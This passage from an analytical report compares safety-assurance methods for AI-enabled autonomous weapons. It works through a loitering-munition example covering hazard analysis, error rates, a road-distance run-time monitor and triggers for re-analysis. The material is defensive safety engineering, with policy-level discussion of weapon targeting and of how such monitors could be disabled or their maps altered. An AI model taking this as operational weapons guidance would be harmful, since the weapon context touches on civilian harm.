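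| Deliberate attack | A red team has tried to cause each Catastrophic hazard, and its results are in the same record as accidental causes |
| Interaction among systems | Joint tests with every other system that the analysis counts as a safeguard |
| Human role at machine speed | Each human check takes less time than is available, and the person has information from another source than the function being checked |
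| Change after fielding | A written list of changes to the weapon, its surroundings and its opponents that reopen the analysis |

Cruise's remote monitoring would have failed the test for human checks, because the car was moving again before staff connected to its video. Patriot would have failed the test for interaction, because it relied on a transponder reply that nobody checked after the aircraft took off.

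### Assurance cases for components and whole systems

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers start with a claim, such as "the munition does not attack civilian vehicles in its permitted area", and divide it into smaller claims until each rests on a test result, an analysis or a stated assumption. A reviewer can then challenge a particular step.

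The University of York has published two widely cited guides. The first, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), covers a single learned component in six stages, from setting the scope to deployment. An early stage turns a safety requirement into something engineers can measure on a network. In a driving example, a car must identify pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away. The matching requirement is that the network's box around a pedestrian be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that fits.

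A later stage checks the trained network. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a detector for stop signs in fog. Engineers can use the DeepCert tool to prove that fog below a certain density will not change the label the network gives to any image in the verification set. The proof does not cover other images, or real fog that differs from the mathematical model.

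Engineers have applied AMLAS to a wildfire alarm, an emergency braking system and software that recommends treatment for sepsis. The most independent trial is *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), by Markus Borg and colleagues. It presents a complete safety case for the braking system, a demonstrator that ran in a simulator. AMLAS required 34 pieces of evidence for that one component.

The most useful evidence comes from a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer. Once it was in use, a hazard appeared that nobody had identified during design. The software could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the developers had to reopen the original hazard analysis. This supports monitoring after deployment and shows that a careful process can miss a hazard at the start. Paterson and colleagues list how to justify the choice of data as an open question, and the Navy's templates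 did not answer it either.

AMLAS mainly covers networks that learn from labelled examples before use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends it to software that learns by trial and error. Both start from the results of a hazard analysis of the whole system, which someone else must do first.

The second guide, first issued in 2022, partly covers this. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) ask engineers to define the conditions in which the system may operate, then look for dangerous combinations of a situation and a decision. If engineers describe those conditions too coarsely, they can miss a hazard. An office robot's engineers, for example, might list "walls" and forget that its laser sensor cannot detect translucent ones. For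 the munition, "vehicles" would be too coarse a category if it did not separate buses from other vehicles.

SACE also has a stage for what happens when a system leaves its permitted conditions. One example is a farm robot that is allowed to work in rain but not snow, and cannot tell when sleet has become snow. Engineers must show that a system recognises in time when it crosses the boundary in either direction, and that it does not switch rapidly back and forth. If the system cannot sense the condition directly, they may use a substitute measurement. For example, a munition trained only on summer images could treat any temperature below 3°C as possible snow and not attack.

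SACE does not cover groups of collaborating machines or safety work after deployment. It also assumes that someone has already defined "sufficiently safe", which is a large assumption for a weapon.

### The car industry's standard and the British rules

ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that arise when a vehicle works as designed but is not good enough for the situation, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They reduce known hazards by changing the design or restricting the vehicle's use, and search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road tests. They also look for triggering conditions, such as low sun that blinds a camera. For the munition, a luggage rack on a bus could be one.

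The automotive standard is well suited to hazards that FMEA misses, but it excludes cybersecurity threats. A military would also have to rewrite the standard's definition of harm, because a weapon, unlike a car, is sometimes meant to injure people. Carmakers' use of the standard shows that engineers can apply it to real products, but it doesn't show how many crashes the standard prevents.

Britain has gone further than the United States in writing rules for military AI. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) requires projects to analyse the hazards that AI introduces, including security hazards and faults in training data. Engineers must show that the system behaves safely on inputs from outside the approved operating conditions. After retraining, they must test old behaviour as well as new, because a network can lose one ability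 while gaining another.

JSP 936 requires projects to retest after an update ("must") but only recommends that they take care that AI works properly within a larger group of systems ("should"). Both friendly-fire cases went wrong at that larger level.

The ministry describes the rules as an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools do not exist yet. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) argues that British contracts still need to change to fit how AI works. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the ministry's newer handbook treats assurance as a repeated cycle and calls for documents on the whole system as well as the model. These rules are sensible, but there is no public evidence yet that they have made a weapon safer.

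### Run-time monitors

A run-time monitor is a simple device or program that watches a more complex one during operation and intervenes before it exceeds a limit. Engineers do not need to understand the complex part fully if they can show that the monitor always works.

The best-known military example of such a monitor checks a human pilot's flying. Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16s with a system that compares the jet's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the jet is about to hit the ground and the pilot does not react, the system rolls the jet upright and makes it climb. It has saved several pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness. The system works without identifying why the pilot did not react, and a monitor for a neural network would likewise work without identifying why the network was wrong.

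*ACCESS* (2024) argues that some safety work for autonomous machines must move from development to operation. Its example is an underwater vehicle with a safety controller that engineers could describe and check mathematically. The MAA (2025), the British military aviation regulator, wrote that it could not yet prescribe how to resolve the gaps in verifying AI "without architectural mitigation", meaning protection provided by the design of the surrounding system.

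Monitors work well for limits that engineers can write down, such as position, height, speed and time. They cannot reliably check the label the munition assigns to an object, but they can restrict where and when a wrong label leads to a dive. A monitor's response must also be safe, which the Cruise car's pullover was not.

### Proposals made for weapons

*Risks and Control Measures for Assuring the Safety of Trustworthy Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) collects measures from published research, including routes for uncrewed ships that avoid GPS jamming, software that switches to a secure mode during an attack, manual control, and set trials after updates to less critical components. The list is a useful prompt, but the review did not test any of the measures. Its method is also unclear, because the search was supposed to be limited to studies from 2023, yet many of the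 measures come from other years.

A list of measures cannot replace a hazard analysis. For example, the review suggests that agents destroy themselves if they lose communication, an idea it takes from a 2013 paper on cyber weapons. A cyber weapon self-destructs by deleting a program, but the munition would explode, and an opponent with a radio jammer could make it do so in a village of their choosing.

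Cummings argues that weapons act too fast for people to supervise each attack, so she wants people to certify them beforehand, based on much better testing. She suggests that the United Nations, NATO and interested countries develop specific test protocols together, and that companies help pay for physical test ranges.

Her evidence for ranges comes from driverless cars, but their unexpected failures emerged on public streets, where nobody controlled the traffic. On a range, staff choose the objects and the weather. Range tests would reveal effects of glare, dust and vibration that a simulation leaves out, but they could still miss failures involving objects that staff didn't think to include, such as a bus.

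Current US practice relies mostly on existing rules. At a September 2025 workshop, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI described interpreting current safety and cybersecurity requirements "through an AI lens" instead of adding new ones, according to SERC, a university research centre that works for the Pentagon. This avoids duplication, but the existing safety standard contains almost nothing on neural networks.

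At the same workshop, Elena Charnetzki of MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, presented a more practical example from work for DTE&A, the office that oversees testing during development. The team used STPA to plan tests of a language model that retrieves documents for intelligence analysts. They traced errors through the work of both the model and its users, and looked at protections such as vetting inputs and training users. The published summary does not include a count of hazards, and the system was not a weapon.

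*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes assurance cases for the Pentagon, with evidence ranging from records of training data to cybersecurity tests. The last phase of the process is maintaining the case after the system is fielded. The process is meant to combine speed with rigour, but it is still a proposal and has no record yet of achieving both.

### Coverage of the seven requirements

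In the two tables, "full" means a method includes steps for the whole requirement, and "partial" means it covers some of the requirement or sets a goal without a way to reach it. The marks are judgements about scope, so a full mark does not mean that anyone has shown the method to prevent accidents.

| Requirement | Fault trees and FMEA | STPA | AMLAS | SACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour without failure | None: they trace failures | Full: examines each command in context | Partial: relies on hazards found by others | Full: examines decisions in each situation |
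| Learned functions | Partial: can list data faults, but without rates | Partial: treats the network as one box | Full: covers data, training and tests, mainly for labelled examples | Partial: leaves the component to AMLAS |
| Conditions outside the training data | None: they assume a known environment | Partial: depends on the analyst thinking of them | Partial: records assumptions and calls for monitoring | Full: has a stage for leaving permitted conditions |
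| Deliberate attack | None: rates assume chance | Partial: STPA-Sec adds attacks but does not rank them | Partial: tests robustness, mainly to conditions such as fog | None: focuses on accidental hazards |
| Interaction among systems | Partial: can show shared causes that analysts know of | Partial: covers only systems in the diagram | None: covers one component | Partial: leaves out collaborating machines |
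| Human role at machine speed | Partial: counts human errors, not poor information | Full: examines delays, feedback and beliefs | Partial: considers people as a fallback | Partial: covers handover to a person |
| Change after fielding | None: they describe one configuration | Partial: analysts can repeat it, but it sets no trigger | Partial: repeats deployment checks after updates | None: stops at deployment |

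| Requirement | ISO 21448 | JSP 936 | Run-time monitors | Ranges and certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour without failure | Full: this is its purpose | Partial: requires an analysis but names no method | Partial: stop only what breaks a written limit | Partial: reveal it only in staged conditions |
| Learned functions | Partial: looks for weaknesses, with little on training | Partial: sets rules for data, but no error limits | Partial: limit the harm from errors, not their number | Partial: measure errors without explaining them |
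| Conditions outside the training data | Partial: searches for unknown scenarios within the intended use | Partial: requires safe behaviour but not a method | Partial: need a sensor that can detect the boundary | Partial: limited to what staff can stage |
| Deliberate attack | None: excludes it | Partial: includes security hazards, without a method | Partial: work if the attacker cannot reach them | Partial: depend on the red team's skill |
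| Interaction among systems | Partial: one vehicle among other road users | Partial: only recommends care | Partial: can keep vehicles apart, not coordinate targets | Partial: can include friendly systems, not the enemy's |
| Human role at machine speed | Partial: covers foreseeable misuse | Partial: requires a division of tasks, not a time limit | Partial: can act when people are too slow | Partial: can measure reaction times |
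| Change after fielding | Partial: includes monitoring in use | Partial: requires retests but leaves other triggers to projects | Partial: limits can outlast retraining | Partial: need new trials for each version |

No entry in either table has a full mark for deliberate attack, interaction or change after fielding. All three depend on people outside the programme, including opponents, other manufacturers and later maintainers. A developer can apply STPA, SACE and AMLAS to its own munition, but it needs the military's help to test the munition against realistic attacks, fly it beside another company's product or learn what happened in service.

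### One hazard from identification to re-analysis

One hazard is that the example munition attacks a civilian vehicle. Analysts using STPA record the unsafe action, which is the software giving "engage" while a civilian vehicle is in view. They trace one cause to the network, which may give a bus or a tractor a high score. SACE then requires them to state the permitted conditions, which are daylight, no snow and open country. Developers using AMLAS collect overhead pictures of buses, tractors and minibuses and count the errors for each type separately.

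The army decides to accept at most one attack on a civilian vehicle in 10,000 missions. Planners expect such a vehicle to come into view on one mission in five. On a range and in recorded flights, testers stage 6,000 independent encounters with civilian vehicles, and the software would have dived in 30 of them:

P(wrong dive) = 1/5 × 30/6,000 = 1/1,000

This is ten times too high. More training might help, but 27 of the 30 errors happened near roads, so the engineers add a monitor to the flight computer:

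*The flight computer must not start a dive at any point within 350 metres of a mapped road.*

The distance allows 50 metres for the blast and the width of the road, plus the 300 metres by which a false satellite position could misdirect the munition in the earlier security example. The monitor uses the map and navigation sensors but not the network's label, so mislabelling a bus does not affect it. Because the monitor is ordinary code, engineers can test its conditions one by one. A red team also tries to alter the map.

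P(wrong dive) = 1/5 × 3/6,000 = 1/10,000

The result appears to meet the target, but three errors are too few for a precise rate. At 95% confidence, the true average could be as high as 7.8 errors in 6,000 encounters:

P(wrong dive) could be up to 1/5 × 7.8/6,000 ≈ 1/3,800

The army therefore limits the munition to areas where a civilian vehicle comes into view on only one mission in 20. If the mix of vehicles and places stays the same:

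P(wrong dive) is below 1/20 × 7.8/6,000 ≈ 1/15,000

With these limits, the munition will no longer attack tanks on roads, so the troops it protects need another weapon or a soldier who selects those targets. An analyst would record this gap under the hazard of leaving an enemy vehicle free to attack.

The monitor also preserves some evidence. When it blocks a dive, the munition is still flying and can transmit the image. Staff can then count how often it tried to attack a civilian vehicle near a road. The tests predict very few such cases in 1,000 missions:

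1,000 × 1/20 × 27/6,000 ≈ 0.2

A count of three would occur by chance less than once in 500 such periods, so the army renews its analysis when the count reaches three. That count would suggest that the vehicles or the surroundings differ from those in the tests. Jamming could block the reports, so a low count is reassuring only if most munitions stay in contact.

Any change to the network's weights is also a trigger. Suppose engineers retrain it to recognise military lorries as well as tanks. The analysts reopen the list of unsafe actions, because many civilians drive lorries. Testers run 6,000 new encounters, which the developers have not seen and so cannot have tuned the network to pass. This time 20 errors occur away from roads:

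P(wrong dive) = 1/20 × 20/6,000 = 1/6,000

The update fails even if the new network finds more tanks. The army can keep the old version, use the new one only in emptier areas, or ask for more training. Without the trigger, the old approval would have covered the new network.

### Replacing the old methods or adding to them

The case for replacement is that one method would be simpler than five. SACE has 31 activities and the 2021 version of AMLAS has 17, and a team would still have to cover STPA, security and the Navy's 14 tasks for learned functions. Several of these processes require their own description of the same operating conditions. Each description takes time to write, and someone can update one and forget the others. If STPA finds everything the older methods find, as Leveson claims, fault trees would also be unnecessary.

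The munition still has an arming switch whose contacts can weld, and fault trees and FMEA handle that kind of failure well. An official deciding whether to accept the risk also needs failure rates, which STPA does not produce. The York guides, AMLAS and SACE, are designed as supplements. AMLAS needs a system hazard analysis, and SACE assumes an established safety process runs alongside it. Unlike most of the alternatives, MIL-STD-882E requires a named official to accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it.

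A supplement is therefore the better choice, provided it has one hazard record and one description of the operating conditions. Programmes can keep the cost down by applying the full set only to learned functions that could kill someone. The munition's target finder would need it, but software that predicts when to replace the munition's battery probably would not.

More analysis can also add documentation without improving understanding. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the document was full of errors and had missed the key dangers, largely because the people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway.

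*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists weak guidance on building good arguments, difficulty in expressing uncertainty, and confirmation bias among the criticisms of assurance cases. An engineer asked to argue that a weapon is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) quotes a NASA report that calls assurance cases the most suitable method for increasingly autonomous systems, but also notes that the EU's aviation safety agency did not explicitly mention them in its machine learning guidance.

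One safeguard is to pay a separate team to argue that the weapon is unsafe. A programme could also test its analysts by giving them the design of a system that has already caused an accident, without telling them about the accident, as in the nuclear plant comparison of STPA with older methods. If they miss the cause, their report on a new weapon deserves less trust.

### Uses that nobody can assure

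Some people conclude that certain weapons should not be built or used. Leveson wants AI kept out of nuclear command because nobody can assure it. Cummings calls generative AI "highly unsuitable" for weapons and wrote a 2025 conference paper on prohibiting it in weapon control. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for bans on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and for limits on where, when and against what the rest may be used.

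The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that a concept might be impossible to deliver safely, but thinks it much more likely that developers can find a safe way to deliver it. That optimism is easier to justify for a class of technology than for a particular use. Cummings similarly considers a general ban on AI in weapons impractical, because the same AI can run a smart home or plan an airliner's route.

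Her objection is much weaker against excluding a use. In a city, a civilian vehicle would be in view on every mission and almost every point would be within 350 metres of a road. The munition's monitor would block nearly every dive, so a commander who wanted to use it there would have to switch the monitor off:

P(wrong dive) = 1 × 30/6,000 = 1/200

The army should expect about 50 attacks on civilian vehicles in 10,000 missions. The same network met the target in open country, so an official could reasonably approve it there and forbid it in cities without taking a position on AI in general.

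A programme could exclude a use whenever engineers cannot describe its conditions, the weapon cannot detect that it has left them, or no independent check can act in time. This rule would exclude some weapons that might have worked well, and an opponent may not follow it. Military pressure can also weaken it. A commander whose troops are losing a battle on the edge of a city will want the road limit removed, and if soldiers can change the map themselves, the limit may last only until the first emergency. Requiring a code from a higher headquarters would slow that decision and identify who made it.
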